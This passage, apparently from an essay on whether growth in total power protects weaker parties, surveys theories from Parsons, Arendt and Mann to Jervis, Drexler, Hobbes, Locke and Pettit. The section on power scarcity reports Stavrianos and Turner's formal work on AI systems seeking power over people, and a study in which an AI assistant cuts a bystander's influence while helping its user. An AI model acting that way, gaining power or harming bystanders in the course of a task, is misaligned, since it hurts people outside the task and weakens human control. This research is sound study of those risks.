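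The comparison also covers cases in which power is zero-sum. In an economy with no net new investment, one person can get richer only if another gets poorer. Parsons thought politics could work the same way until leaders persuaded people to take on new obligations. His example of newly created power was the New Deal, the expansion of the American government's role in the economy in the 1930s. Power could also shrink, as credit does in a run on a bank. Parsons thought McCarthyism, the 1950s campaign of accusations against supposed communists, had this effect because it undermined the trust that government relied on.

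Mills could accept all of this. As Read points out, even if Parsons was right about the nature of power, an American elite might still have been gaining it at everyone else's expense. Suppose a society's total power doubles from 100 units to 200, while the elite's power grows from 50 to 160. Everyone else's then falls from 50 to 40.

### What the comparison leaves out

Baldwin, in *Money and Power* (1971), argued that Parsons and Deutsch were wrong to compare political power with money, and that its economic counterpart was purchasing power. Money is something a person has, while purchasing power is a relation in which a buyer gets someone to sell. A person can have one without the other. An American quarter buys nothing from a French vending machine, and a customer with an honest face may get groceries on credit without any money.

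This is much the same as the distinction between capacity and power. We therefore cannot infer from a society's total capacity what its members can get one another to do.

Chazel (1964), in *Réflexions sur la conception parsonienne du pouvoir et de l'influence*, objected that Parsons made power symbolic and necessarily legitimate. Chazel thought power was a concrete capacity that rests on control of force and exists before anyone recognizes it as legitimate. For example, a warlord who seizes a valley can collect taxes on the first day, before anyone there trusts him. Parsons could reply that the warlord will collect more, and with fewer soldiers, once people do trust him. Both points may be true, in which case some of the power that Parsons traced to trust began as force.

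The British sociologist Anthony Giddens made the best-known criticism in *'Power' in the Recent Writings of Talcott Parsons* (1968). He argued that Parsons set aside or ignored most of what was at issue with those who see power as coercion, and so was at least as partisan as they were. Because Parsons built legitimacy and collective goals into his definition of power, he lost sight of who rules whom. Giddens thought the real dispute was about how people come to share values and what keeps them in agreement. For example, villagers may trust their bank because it has always been honest, or because the banker also owns the newspaper.

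In a later book (1984), Giddens himself wrote that power enables people as well as constraining them and is not inherently oppressive. Read finds this true but too general, since even a slaveholder's power "enables" slaves to accomplish certain tasks. He wants to know which ways of exercising power leave people more able to choose and act for themselves.

Read similarly complains that Parsons never explains how a gain for the whole system becomes a gain for anyone in it. He likens Parsons to an economist who can track a country's GDP but says nothing about median household income. In Parsons's theory, citizens create power for the government and then obey it. Parsons had a democracy in mind, but people could do the same under an oligarchy.

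### Arendt on acting together

The political theorist Hannah Arendt gave ordinary people a larger role. In her view, power belongs to a group, never to one person. It arises when people act together and "vanishes the moment they disperse". A crowd that fills a square to demand an election has this kind of power and loses it when everyone goes home.

Read doubts that Arendt, whom writers often group with Parsons, was concerned with amounts of power, since on her account a group either has power or doesn't. She valued public life regardless of what people use it to achieve. Read gives the example of voting for a candidate, which also helps keep elections going as a practice. Unlike Parsons, Arendt connected a group's power with its members' actions, because she thought individuals could distinguish themselves by what they did in public.

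Arendt also held that power and violence are opposites. She thought this explained why well-organized guerrillas in Vietnam could defeat a much better armed American military, and why totalitarian rulers turn to terror when their power has gone. But Read argues that the guerrillas used violence very effectively, and that Arendt herself said such rulers need a "power basis" of secret police and informers. He thinks she makes the zero-sum theorists' mistake in reverse, by reserving the word "power" for cooperation.

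Arendt's definition makes power a poor guide to safety. If soldiers fire on the crowd in the square, people will run and, by her account, lose their power. The soldiers may refuse, since an army is also a group of people who have to act together. But then the crowd is safe because of what the soldiers decided, and a different regiment might have decided otherwise.

### Mann's cage

In *The Sources of Social Power* (1986), the sociologist Michael Mann combined the views of Parsons and his critics. He distinguished collective power, which people have jointly over nature or third parties, from distributive power, which some people have over others. People can increase their collective power by cooperating. But large-scale cooperation requires some of them to supervise and coordinate the rest. Mann thought this gave the supervisors an advantage that the others find hard to overcome, because they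 have no comparable organization of their own.

Suppose a hundred farmers dig an irrigation canal that raises each farmer's harvest from 10 sacks of grain to 30. They appoint a keeper to run the sluice gates and decide when each field gets water. The farmers have gained power over drought, but the keeper can now ruin any one of them by leaving a gate shut, which nobody could do when they all relied on rain. They could dismiss him if they acted together, but each may be afraid to complain first.

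People who lose out as a society's total power grows may also find it hard to leave. Mann used Parsons's theory in a speculative account of the first states, which emerged around 3000 BC in Mesopotamia, Egypt, China and elsewhere. These states created an enormous amount of new power, but Mann thought most people outside the ruling elite lost heavily. They were in a kind of cage, because their way of life tied them to particular places and relationships they could no longer escape. In his view, nobody could separate what was useful about these states from what was exploitative.

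Collective power over third parties presents a further difficulty, because the third parties may lose power as the group gains it. On Read's interpretation of Machiavelli, the Senate and people of Rome could gain power together only by conquering someone else, and they turned on each other when they ran out of enemies. The Romans' total power grew, but the combined power of the Romans and their neighbours may not have. Anyone who claims that total power has grown therefore has to specify whose power they are counting.

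### What a better theory would need

Read also criticizes the zero-sum theorists. The political scientist William Riker advised students of democratic politics to ignore the participants' common advantages, which he admitted were real, and concentrate on "how to win". Read thinks this treats the rules of democracy like the sidelines and referees in a football game, which everyone takes for granted. But parties that lose elections sometimes start civil wars. A losing party will concede only if the rules protect its ability to act in the future, so Read counts creating and preserving such rules as an exercise of power too.

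Still, Read finds that zero-sum theorists have described political life in much richer detail than their critics have. He particularly admires John Gaventa's 1980 study of quiescence and rebellion in an Appalachian valley. Most critics reject the zero-sum view in a few pages. Dennis Wrong, for example, concluded that there was no real theoretical dispute, because shared power and power at others' expense are both permanent parts of social life. Read agrees that both are always present, but thinks the two sides still disagree about how cooperation and conflict are related.

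He sets five requirements for a better theory:

1. It should cover both conflict and cooperation, including the ways in which opponents sometimes work together.
2. It should be able to describe slavery and dictatorship as well as friendlier relations, and be no more optimistic than the zero-sum view.
3. People should be able to use it to criticize a regime, and not only to defend one.
4. It should trace gains in total power to individuals, households and classes.
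5. It should explain whether democratic rules increase the amount of political power or only redistribute it.

Read leaves open whether a society's power has grown when some people gain power and others lose it. If growth requires only that the total rise, a tyrant's gains could make up for everyone else's losses. If it requires that nobody lose power, no reform that takes power from a tyrant could qualify. The recipients and controllers both gained capacity, which meets even the stricter standard, but a theory also has to explain what the groups can do to each other.

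Read finds Mark Haugaard's work on democracy promising. Haugaard argues that total power is greater under democratic rules because a party that loses this time may win next time, whereas the loser of a fight without rules may remain powerless for good. Read adds that losers need a real prospect of winning, not only the right to vote and stand for office. A minority that the same majority outvotes in every election gains little power in the way Haugaard describes, and such minorities often have the least power to begin with.

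### A theorem about scarcity

Parsons had no formula for a society's total power, but Stavrianos and Turner (2021), in *Generalizing POWER to multi-agent games*, give one for the players of a game. They are interested in when AI systems would take power from people, but their result applies to players of any kind. They capitalize POWER to distinguish their technical term from the everyday word.

They start from a definition for a single agent, which *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* (2019) describes as the ability to achieve a wide variety of goals. In simplified form, it is

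POWER = E[ max r(a) ]

where r(a) is the reward that action *a* brings, max picks out the best available action, and E is the average over the goals the agent might have. Suppose a customer is equally likely to want tea or coffee, and getting the right drink is worth 1. In a café that serves both, her POWER is 1. In a café that serves only tea, it is ½.

With several players, what each can achieve depends on the others. The definition becomes

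POWER(i, σ) = E[ max fᵢ(tᵢ, aᵢ, σ₋ᵢ) ]

Here tᵢ is player *i*'s goal, aᵢ is an action *i* could take, and σ₋ᵢ is how everyone else plays. The function fᵢ gives *i*'s expected reward. To find a player's POWER, we hold the other players' behaviour fixed, work out the best she could do for each goal she might have, and average the results.

Stavrianos and Turner then consider constant-sum games, in which the players' rewards always add up to the same number, c, whatever happens. Their theorem is that

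Σ POWER(i, σ) ≥ c

The two sides are equal only in a Nash equilibrium, where no player could do better by changing only her own strategy. The best payoff a player could get, given the others' strategies, is at least as large as her actual payoff. The actual payoffs add up to c, so the best payoffs add up to at least c. They add up to exactly c only if every player is already getting her best payoff.

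In their chess example, a win is worth 1 and a loss −1, and a draw counts as a win for Black, so the rewards always add up to 0. When two beginners play, both play so badly that a good player could beat either of them. Each therefore has a POWER of 1, for a total of 2, although only one will win. When two players never make a mistake, the total is 0.

Turner at first expected total power to stay constant however people played. Daniel Kokotajlo, commenting on the post, found it odd that total power is greater when everyone plays worse. In rock-paper-scissors, for example, if Ann always plays rock and Ben always plays scissors, Ben loses every round. But his POWER is 1, the same as Ann's, because he could win every round by switching to paper. A player's POWER depends on how well the others play, not on how well she plays, so it includes opportunities she may never notice.

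Stavrianos and Turner suggest that power becomes scarcer as agents get smarter. The theorem only partly supports this, since it does not show that every improvement lowers the total. If Ben switches to paper, the total is still 2, because Ann could now win every round with scissors. The total falls to 0 when both choose at random, with each move equally likely.

The theorem is also compatible with Parsons's claim, because c is fixed only within a particular game. If two groups divide a harvest of 100 sacks, their POWERs in equilibrium sum to 100. If they divide 8,200 sacks the next year, the total is 8,200, and both groups may have more than before. But if the groups are competing to govern, and winning is still worth 1 and losing −1, a bigger harvest does not change the total.

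### When goals are partly shared

Stavrianos and Turner propose a general principle of "power-scarcity", that one player's gain in POWER tends to come at another's expense. They have proved a result only for constant-sum games, in which the players' payoffs always add up to the same total, and people's interests are rarely that opposed. When a reader asked whether the principle held in other games, Stavrianos replied that it was a conjecture.

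A follow-up from the same project, *Game-theoretic Alignment in terms of Attainable Utility*, proposes a score for how far players' interests agree. The score is the highest total payoff the players could reach together, minus the sum of each player's best possible payoff. It is 4 − 6, or −2, in a prisoner's dilemma, where both players do better if both cooperate but each is tempted to cheat. It is also −2 in matching pennies, where one player wins exactly what the other loses. The scores match only by coincidence, because of the sizes of the rewards. How any such score relates to the scarcity of POWER remained an open question.

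Stavrianos and Turner suspect that players with identical goals all have as much POWER as they could, but this needs a qualification. Suppose two friends want to meet, and each goes to a dull café because she expects the other there. Meeting there is worth 1 to each, meeting at a better café would be worth 5, and missing each other is worth nothing. Neither can do better by changing her plans alone, so each has a POWER of only 1. If they agree to switch, each has 5, and the total rises from 2 to 10. Neither friend has lost anything or become richer. Parsons and Arendt had gains of this kind in mind, though on a much larger scale.

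People can also lose power to someone who isn't hostile to them. In *When Assisting One Disempowers Another*, Yang, Cakmak and colleagues (2025) simulated small grids on which a user and a bystander each try to reach their own targets while an AI assistant moves boxes to help the user. They measured how much each party's actions affected what happened next, and compared the results under the trained assistant with those under a reference assistant, such as one that acts at random.

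The trained assistant reduced the bystander's influence in 27% to 96% of the environments, depending on the conditions. Nobody had trained it to do so, but a box that it moves out of the user's way may block a corridor that the bystander needs. One party's gain can therefore harm another even when their aims don't conflict. How often the assistant reduced the bystander's influence varied greatly with its objective, even when the grid layout stayed the same.

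### Whether growth protects those with least power

Collective power protects weak people against some dangers directly. A poor farmer beside the canal no longer goes hungry in a dry year, and an army that keeps out invaders defends the poor as well as landowners. Neither protection makes people safer from whoever runs the canal or commands the army.

People with less power can be protected if those at the top need them. A bank fails if its depositors lose trust in it, and a government that depends on taxpayers and soldiers weakens itself if it ruins them. But this protects only people whose cooperation matters and who can withdraw it together. One customer closing a small account doesn't threaten a bank. Labourers who could stop a landowner's harvest lost this protection when he bought a machine to do their work, even though the farm may have produced more grain than ever.

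It therefore matters how a society's power grows. Its weaker members have more to bargain with if power grows because the society needs more people to cooperate, and less if it grows because the society can manage without them, even if their incomes rise just as fast. The hundred farmers are safer from the keeper of the sluice gates if he needs all of them to clear the silt from the canal each spring. If ten are enough, he can quarrel with the other ninety and still get the canal cleared.

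## The view that strong defence can make a weaker party safe

The ninety farmers whom the keeper of the sluice gates doesn't need have lost their bargaining power, but they may still be able to protect their grain. If a stout door costs one sack and breaking it down costs fifty, they can be safe from a much richer thief, even the keeper himself, though a door won't help them if he shuts off the water. On this view, relative strength matters less the easier defence is, and a weak party with good enough defences could largely stop worrying about how fast its rivals grow.

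### The security dilemma

Even states that only want to be left alone can face the security dilemma, in which one state's efforts to protect itself make others less secure. In *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma*, Jervis (1978) asks when the dilemma arises and how states can escape it. A family can put bars on its windows without alarming its neighbours. But before the First World War, Britain needed a navy large enough to keep its shipping lanes open. Such a navy could also raid other countries' coasts and cut off their trade, so Germany had reason to feel threatened whatever Britain intended.

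Jervis argues that the dilemma depends mainly on whether attack or defence has the advantage and whether states can tell defensive weapons from offensive ones.

The offence-defence balance is the cost of attacking successfully relative to the cost of defending. Jervis's test is whether a state must spend more or less than a dollar on defence to offset each dollar its rival spends on forces that could attack. If fifty cents is enough, the state can offset an extra $100 million of the rival's spending on such forces with $50 million of its own. If this alarms the rival, the rival needs only $25 million to restore its own safety, and the arms race soon dies out.

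The balance between offence and defence depends mostly on geography and technology. Attackers usually have to cross open ground while defenders fire from cover, and seas, rivers and mountains make the crossing harder. Jervis thinks that if all states were self-sufficient islands, only very weak ones would be vulnerable. States have also created obstacles. Russia gave its railways a wider gauge than its neighbours', which would slow supplies to an invading army, but also to Russia's own army if it invaded them.

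If states can tell defensive weapons from offensive ones, they can protect themselves without frightening anyone. In 1922 Japan accepted a navy 60% the size of America's, and in return the United States agreed not to fortify its Pacific islands. A Japanese diplomat later described his country's aim as "a strength insufficient for attack and adequate for defense". Japan had agreed to stay weaker and still thought itself safe. But by 1930 it wanted 70% of America's strength in heavy cruisers, and its spokesman argued that at 60% the Americans would be able to attack.

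Jervis combines the two variables into four cases.

| | Attack has the advantage | Defence has the advantage |
|---|---|---|
| **Weapons look alike** | Doubly dangerous. Peaceful states arm and behave like aggressors. | The dilemma remains, but states can often be safe together. |
| **Defensive weapons look different** | No dilemma, but aggression is possible. Peaceful states get some warning. | Doubly stable. Peaceful states have no reason to buy offensive weapons. |

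Jervis thinks that defence has had the advantage in most periods, but that offensive and defensive weapons have been hard to tell apart, since the armies that support forts can usually also attack. Europe before the First World War came close to the doubly dangerous case, in which attack has the advantage and looks the same as defence, because its leaders believed that attack would win quickly, although trenches and machine guns favoured the defence. He thinks the same Europe would have been doubly stable, with defence both stronger and distinguishable from attack, if its leaders had understood their own weapons.

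For a weak party with a hostile neighbour, the cost of defence matters more than whether offensive weapons can be told apart from defensive ones. Recognizing an invasion force helps the weak party only if it can afford to respond.

### How cheap defence changes the example

After the unequal growth, the recipients have 200 units of capacity and the controllers have 8,000. If one unit of defence offsets fifty units of attack, the recipients can hold off up to 10,000 units and are safe. If it offsets only ten, they can hold off 2,000 and the controllers will overrun them.

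| One unit of defence offsets | At the start (20 against 80) | After growth (200 against 8,000) |
|---|---|---|
| 3 units of attack | Not safe: holds off 60 | Not safe: holds off 600 |
| 10 units of attack | Safe: holds off 200 | Not safe: holds off 2,000 |
| 50 units of attack | Safe: holds off 1,000 | Safe: holds off 10,000 |

The controllers' lead has grown from four to one to forty to one, but this makes the recipients less safe only if one unit of defence offsets somewhere between four and forty units of attack. Below four they were never safe, and above forty they still are. (A real contest would give each side a chance of winning instead of a sharp line, as contest functions do.)

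Strong defence gives the recipients a large but limited margin of safety. If each group grew again at its earlier rate, the recipients would have 2,000 units and the controllers 800,000. Even if each unit of defence could hold off fifty units of attack, the recipients could hold off only 100,000. So if the controllers keep growing faster and are willing to use their resources to attack, a fixed advantage for defence only postpones the danger.

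### Deterrence by a fixed amount of retaliation

Nuclear weapons may get around this problem. Jervis accepts the general view that no defence can stop a nuclear attack, but an attacker would also destroy itself if its victim could still strike back. He thinks the result is much the same as if defence had the advantage.

To deter an attack, a state needs a second-strike capability, meaning weapons that would survive a surprise attack and could then destroy the attacker's cities. Missiles on submarines suit this because they are hard to find and are not the main weapon for sinking other submarines. Each side can then decide how many missiles it needs based on how much destruction would deter the other, regardless of how many the other has. Jervis reports that the United States was spending less than 1% of its national product on deterring a direct attack.

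Suppose the recipients need 150 units to build a force that could do more damage than the controllers could ever gain by attacking. They couldn't build it when they had 20 units, but they can with 200. It would protect them equally well whether the controllers had 8,000 units or 800,000, provided the extra wealth didn't give the controllers a way to stop it. The recipients would be safer than before, although their share of total capacity had fallen. Hobbes's weak man likewise needs only a fixed amount of strength, enough to kill a sleeping enemy.

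However, a rich enough rival might buy a way to block retaliation. Jervis warns that effective anti-submarine weapons, or a way to shield cities, would undermine deterrence. A state may need only a fixed amount of retaliation, but making sure it gets through can cost more as the rival spends more.

Deterrence is also less effective against smaller harms. Few people would believe a threat to destroy a city over a fishing ground, because the side that carried it out would suffer the same destruction. Jervis expects violence below the nuclear level to remain a problem even in the doubly stable case.

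### Drexler's argument from abundance

If growth gave everyone enough, powerful parties might not want to attack. The engineer Eric Drexler made this argument in a talk, *Paretotopian Goal Alignment* (Drexler 2018), and again in a 2024 essay with the same title. He calls a future "Paretotopian" if almost everyone would strongly prefer it to the present. The term comes from the economic concept of a Pareto improvement, which makes somebody better off and nobody worse off.

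Suppose two countries each own half of the world's resources, and each must decide whether to share the coming growth or try to grab 90% of the new total.

| Total resources grow | Each country, if they share equally | Country that grabs 90% | The other country |
|---|---|---|---|
| By half | 1.5 times what it had | 2.7 times | 0.3 times |
| A thousandfold | 1,000 times | 1,800 times | 200 times |

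Drexler measures the benefit of resources on a logarithmic scale, so each doubling adds the same amount. On that scale, any reasonable share of a thousandfold expansion provides most of the benefit. Trying to seize more adds little and could start a conflict that ruins everything.

Suppose a country whose grab fails ends up with only what it had at the start. If resources grow by half, the grab is worth trying when the chance of failure is below about 59%. That threshold falls to about 8% if resources grow a thousandfold.

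Drexler's essay *Paretotopian Goal Alignment* notes that the argument requires decision-makers to face the whole expansion as a single choice. On a logarithmic scale, moving from half the total to 90% is worth the same however large the total is, and it looks small only beside a much larger gain. If growth came in steps of 50%, decision-makers would face something like the old temptation to take a larger share at every step.

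On this argument, the unequal growth does make the recipients safer in one way. At the start, the controllers could have added 25% to their wealth by taking everything the recipients had. After the growth, they could add only 2.5%. But even a small gain can be tempting if an attack would take few resources and almost certainly succeed, as it might with a lead of forty to one.

Drexler concedes that the value people place on power over others "remains problematic". A controller who wants more houses can have them built without taking anyone else's, but one who enjoys giving orders needs people to obey, and the number of people doesn't grow a thousandfold when the supply of goods does.

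The essay then makes the claim that matters most for the recipients: "Defensive stability can be established despite asymmetric resource distribution." Drexler adds that one party's resources need not threaten another's security, but he leaves deeper exploration outside the essay's scope. The talk adds only a little, suggesting that genuinely defensive systems would offer a way out of arms races, which is close to Jervis's doubly stable case, and mentioning a related idea about transparency without explaining it. So Drexler develops his argument about motives but mostly asserts the one about defence. Neither the talk nor the essay estimates how much inequality such defences could withstand.

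### Whether anyone can measure the balance

A weaker party relying on defence would need to know whether one unit of defence offsets ten units of attack or fifty, and critics doubt that anyone can find out. In *What Is the Offense-Defense Balance and How Can We Measure It?*, Glaser and Kaufmann respond to complaints that scholars have no agreed definition of the offence-defence balance and cannot measure it. They propose comparing the cost of the forces an attacker needs to take territory with the cost of the forces the defender has deployed. More than twenty years later, Blagden (2021) still asked in *When Does Competition Become Conflict?* whether a meaningful balance exists.

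After the Arab-Israeli war of 1973, early studies concluded that missiles costing $20,000 could defeat tanks costing half a million dollars. Later studies cast doubt on this, and Jervis decided he could make no firm judgment. European leaders had also misjudged the balance between attack and defence before both world wars, expecting attack to win quickly in 1914 and defence to hold in 1939. A weak party that overestimates defence may be defeated before it can correct the mistake.

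Even an improvement in defence may not help at first. *The Offense-Defense Balance and The Costs of Anarchy* models two states that choose how much to arm and whether to attack. In this model, states do best when defence has a strong advantage and worst when attack has a moderate advantage rather than a large one. When attack has a moderate advantage, states need many weapons to deter each other, and any wars they fight are large. These results concern how well states do overall, and a weak state might still prefer a peace with high arms spending to a quick defeat.

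### How the balance changes as both sides invest more

The balance between attack and defence may also depend on how much both sides spend. Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019), in *How does the offense-defense balance scale?*, object to definitions that treat the balance as a fixed ratio. If $3 million of attack is just enough to overcome $1 million of defence, it doesn't follow that $6 million is just enough to overcome $2 million. A wall along half a border is nearly useless because an attacker can walk around it, so doubling its length more than doubles its value.

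Their model of an invasion has a border with several points where an attacker might break through. The defender doesn't know where the attack will come, so it spreads its troops evenly, while the attacker masses its troops at a few points. Suppose there are ten points, neither side can fit more than one unit of troops at any of them, and attackers need to outnumber defenders two to one. If each side has one unit, the attacker sends all of it to a single point, meets a tenth of a unit there, and gets 0.8 units through. With two units each, 1.2 get through. With four each, the amount that gets through falls back to 0.8, and with five each it is zero.

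So growth on both sides first helps the attacker, who can exploit gaps in the defence, and then the defender, who fills them. In the model, once the defender has five units, an attacker of any size fails, because it still cannot fit more than one unit at any point. How many units the defender needs therefore depends on the length of the border, not on the attacker's wealth.

But the model covers only one round of fighting. A much larger army could attack the same point again the next day, after the defenders there had taken losses. Garfinkel and Dafoe suspect that with more rounds, growth would still usually help attack first and then defence, but they have not studied this in depth.

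Their model of cyberattacks works in a similar way. A piece of software has N flaws, and attackers and defenders look for them independently. If their efforts would find A and D flaws respectively, the expected number that the attacker finds and the defender misses is

S = min(N, A) × (N − min(N, D)) / N

Here min means the smaller of two numbers. We use it because nobody can find more flaws than there are. If we assume each unit of capacity can find one flaw, the recipients' growth can either save them or leave them far more exposed.

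| Flaws in the recipients' software | Usable by controllers at the start | Usable by controllers after growth |
|---|---|---|
| 200 | 72 | 0 |
| 1,000 | about 78 | 800 |

With 200 flaws, the recipients can now find them all, and the controllers' other 7,800 units of effort are useless. With 1,000 flaws, the controllers find them all and the recipients find only a fifth. The model assumes that no new flaws appear and that defenders fix whatever they find. Garfinkel and Dafoe add that automated tools might lead both sides to the same flaws, which would help defenders.

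Some kinds of defence do not improve with scale. Suppose each interceptor has an 80% chance of stopping the missile it targets. If ten missiles meet ten interceptors, two get through on average, and if a hundred meet a hundred, twenty do. Garfinkel and Dafoe doubt that defenders could fill the sky with interceptors, because the interceptors would get in each other's way. They think swarms of defensive drones might be able to fill it, since drones can hover and coordinate, but they are far from certain.

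### AI in cyber defence

Recent evidence on AI suggests that defenders can find flaws quickly, but gives more reason to doubt that they can fix them all. The AI company Anthropic has used its Claude models to search for flaws in open-source software, whose code anyone can read. By 2 November 2026, Anthropic (2026) had counted 37,966 possible flaws. Anthropic and its partners had reported 5,087 to the software's maintainers, who had released fixes for 629, about one in eight.

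Anthropic and one of its critics count fixed flaws differently, but on either count far fewer flaws have been fixed than found. Poireault (2026), in *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes*, reports that the critic, Patrick Garrity of the security firm VulnCheck, found only 217 flaws marked as fixed in Anthropic's public ledger. Cornelißen (2026), in *Glasswing*, explains that Anthropic's count of 629 includes every flaw for which maintainers have released a fix, whatever its status in the ledger, and points out that VulnCheck sells vulnerability data.

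Anthropic says human checking is the main bottleneck. Poireault gives the example of Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the widely used program curl and found that 19 of the 34 Anthropic reports he examined described no vulnerability. An attacker can use a flaw as soon as they have a working exploit, while a defender has to confirm the flaw, write a fix and get people to install it. *Dynamic Attack Surfaces* (2026) treats finding and patching flaws as separate limits, so a defender who improves only one can still fall behind.

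These figures don't show that attackers are winning. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) identified 442 published flaws credited to Anthropic and found that attackers had exploited only two of them.

When AI agents have been tested against each other, attack and defence have come out fairly even. *Cybersecurity AI* (2025) put agents into contests where each team attacks its opponents while defending an identical system. According to *Certifying Ghosts* (2026), the agents patched 54.3% of the flaws and gained initial access in 28.3% of cases. The difference was no longer statistically significant when a patch counted only if it kept the system running, or only if the defenders also kept every intruder out. Since both teams had much the same agents, the contests are weak evidence of how a defender would fare against an opponent with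 forty times its resources.

Outside such contests, richer defenders benefit first. In an earlier update, Anthropic reported that the security company Palo Alto Networks had put more than five times its usual number of patches in one release. Murphy and Stone (2025), in *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders*, are more worried about "trailing-edge" organizations, which run old software and spend little on security. They cite a British survey in which only 32% of businesses had a policy of installing security updates within two weeks.

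Murphy and Stone think many of these organizations have been safe mainly because skilled attackers were scarce and had better targets. AI could make them worth attacking too. A party can therefore become less safe because attacks have become easier, even if it has nothing new to steal and its defences are no worse. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) leaves open whether AI helps attackers or defenders more, and says the answer depends partly on choices about who can use the models.

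### Drones over Ukraine

The war in Ukraine provides a real example of the fifty-to-one ratio. Russia attacks Ukrainian cities with long-range Shahed drones, which cost about $20,000 to $50,000 each. Delo.ua's *До 50 разів дешевше за "Шахед"* ("Up to 50 times cheaper than a Shahed") describes small Ukrainian drones that intercept them at a fraction of that price. The American Patriot system can also shoot them down, but each of its missiles costs about $4 million, at least 80 times as much as a Shahed. The cost of stopping the same attack therefore depends heavily on which weapon the defender uses. These prices are per weapon and leave out the cost of interceptors that miss.

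The cheap interceptors lost their advantage when Russia introduced jet-powered drones that fly at up to 650 kilometres an hour. A member of Ukraine's parliament said in NV's *Mass-producing affordable drone interceptors is Ukraine's next major hurdle* (2026) that designers could build interceptors to match them, but that producing enough at a low price would be hard. Stopping one jet drone costs between $2,000 and $4 million, according to Mukhina's *Ukraine's top war charity names only way to save* (2026). Meduza's *Putin claims that Ukraine has no ‘antidote’ to Russia’s new jet-powered drones* (2026) notes that the new drones are expensive for Russia as well.

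Ukraine was shooting down 55% of Russia's jet drones in September 2026, according to *Ukraine's jet-drone kill rate just hit 55%* (Zoria, 2026). By December the rate was 77.4%, according to *How Russia and Ukraine Keep Revising Their Weapons* (Muchitsch, 2026). The number getting through fell from 45 in every hundred to about 23. Russia could cancel this large improvement by launching twice as many drones. Zoria reports that, according to President Zelenskyy, Russian documents showed plans to spend $12 billion on such weapons.

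Ukraine has shown that a weaker country can hold off much of a stronger one's attack. But it has had to keep inventing and building new defences, and Muchitsch identifies ballistic missiles as a dangerous remaining gap. A weaker party that relies on defence has to keep updating it, even if it works today.

### Who can own a defence

The recipients' 200 units protect them only if they can use them together. Suppose each of 200 recipients has one unit and defends a separate house. At fifty to one, each house can hold off 50 units of attack, so the controllers can send 100 units to each of 80 houses and then move on to the next 80. One wall around all the houses might have kept them out, but somebody would have to organize it and decide who guards the gate.

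Individuals are also more fragile than states. Jervis observes that people are easy to kill, and quotes Adam Smith's remark that "there is a great deal of ruin in a nation". A country that loses a battle can mobilize and fight on, but a person may not survive the first attack and so needs a defence that works the first time.

Some cyber defences may be available to small parties. *Certifying Ghosts* reports that a small AI model that organizations can run on their own machines defended them as well as a leading commercial model did. Murphy and Stone note that people who use Apple's devices or Google's infrastructure also benefit from those companies' spending on security. A phone owner can have better protection than she could pay for herself, but she doesn't control it.

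Even a country may not control the defences it depends on. *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026) argues that access to the most advanced AI is becoming part of national cyber defence, and that suppliers can revoke it. The recipients' most likely suppliers are the controllers. AI that the controllers can revoke could protect the recipients from most other attackers, but not from the controllers themselves. If the recipients rely on a state's army instead, they need some reason to expect that whoever commands it will protect them.

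## The view that institutions can protect people with little power of their own

An eighty-year-old widow lives next door to a professional boxer. She would lose a fight with him, but she feels safe because the police would arrest him if he broke in and a court would send him to prison. She doesn't have to match his strength, and she needn't worry if he gets stronger.

Suppose the widow has 1 unit of capacity, the boxer has 10, and the police and courts have 10,000. If the boxer grows to 100 units, the widow's capacity falls from a tenth of his to a hundredth, but she is about as safe as before because he still has no chance against the police. Under a legal order, whether he attacks depends on how his capacity compares with the state's rather than with hers.

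Institutions protect weaker people less well as the stronger party's power approaches the state's. A drug cartel with 20,000 units may bribe or shoot the judge. Money also helps in court, as it did in the neighbours' lawsuit over a strip of land. But the law limited what the poorer neighbour could lose. Although she might have lost the strip, the richer neighbour couldn't hire men to throw her out of her house.

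Proposals to give everyone a share of AI-produced wealth usually depend on institutional protection, because someone has to make those in control keep paying.

### Hobbes's sovereign and Locke's lions

Although Hobbes described power as an excess over others, he thought a government could free its subjects from the race for power. In *Leviathan*, people without a government agree to give up their right to govern themselves to a sovereign, a person or assembly that can then use their combined strength to keep the peace. The sovereign has to be so much stronger than any subject that nobody hopes to gain by breaking the law. Subjects can then safely live modestly even if their neighbors grow richer.

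Hobbes makes people safe from one another by making a sovereign far stronger than all of them. Locke, in *Second Treatise of Government* (1690), thought people would be foolish to accept this if nothing restrained the sovereign. He mocked the idea that they protect themselves from polecats and foxes "but are content, nay, think it safety, to be devoured by lions".

Locke gives his reason in a later chapter, where he argues that living under the arbitrary power of one man who commands 100,000 is much worse than living under that of 100,000 separate men. Nobody can be sure that the commander has better intentions than other people, but his force is 100,000 times as great. Some of the separate men may be robbers, but most of the others will leave a victim alone. He also has a fair chance against any one robber among them, but none against a commander who turns out to be one.

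Hobbes answered that even the worst government does less harm than a war of everyone against everyone. He also thought that a sovereign has little to gain by ruining his subjects, because his strength depends on theirs. Locke accepted that even an absolute monarch will usually stop his subjects from hurting each other. But he compared such a monarch to the owner of working animals, who keeps them from injuring one another because he profits from their labour. On this comparison, the monarch protects his subjects only while they are useful to him, so the labourers whom the landowner replaced with a machine would have reason to fear losing his protection.

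Locke wanted laws that also bind the people who make and enforce them. Hobbes thought this impossible. He argued that if the law stands above the sovereign, someone has to judge and punish the sovereign, and that person is then the real sovereign. If he must be restrained too, someone else has to judge him, and so on without end. Locke thought the people may judge whether their rulers have broken their trust, and may resist them if they have. But he could offer the people no court in which to enforce that judgment.

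### Pettit's two strategies

The Irish philosopher Philip Pettit takes up the same problem in *Republicanism* (1997). He starts from a demanding idea of freedom as non-domination, which means not being exposed to another's unchecked power to interfere, even if that power is never used. A tenant whose landlord can evict her at a week's notice lacks this freedom, however kind he is. If he is so fond of her that eviction is very unlikely, she is secure in the sense that she faces a low probability of harm, but she still has to stay on good terms with him.

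Pettit describes two ways to end domination. One, which he calls reciprocal power, is to make people's resources more equal, so that those who were dominated can defend themselves. The tenant might save enough to move out whenever she likes, or join a tenants' union that can withhold the whole building's rent. Pettit doubts that this is usually enough. Few people can make themselves safe from interference, so most have to rely on threatening to retaliate, which leaves each with some power to interfere with the other.

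Reciprocal power also leaves the tenant dependent on her strength relative to the landlord's. If the landlord buys every other building in town, the tenant can no longer use her savings to rent from someone else.

The other strategy, constitutional provision, is to set up an authority that restrains everyone. A law could bar the landlord from evicting the tenant unless he proves in court that she has broken the lease. She would then be safer from him without becoming any richer, and it would make little difference to her safety if his fortune doubled.

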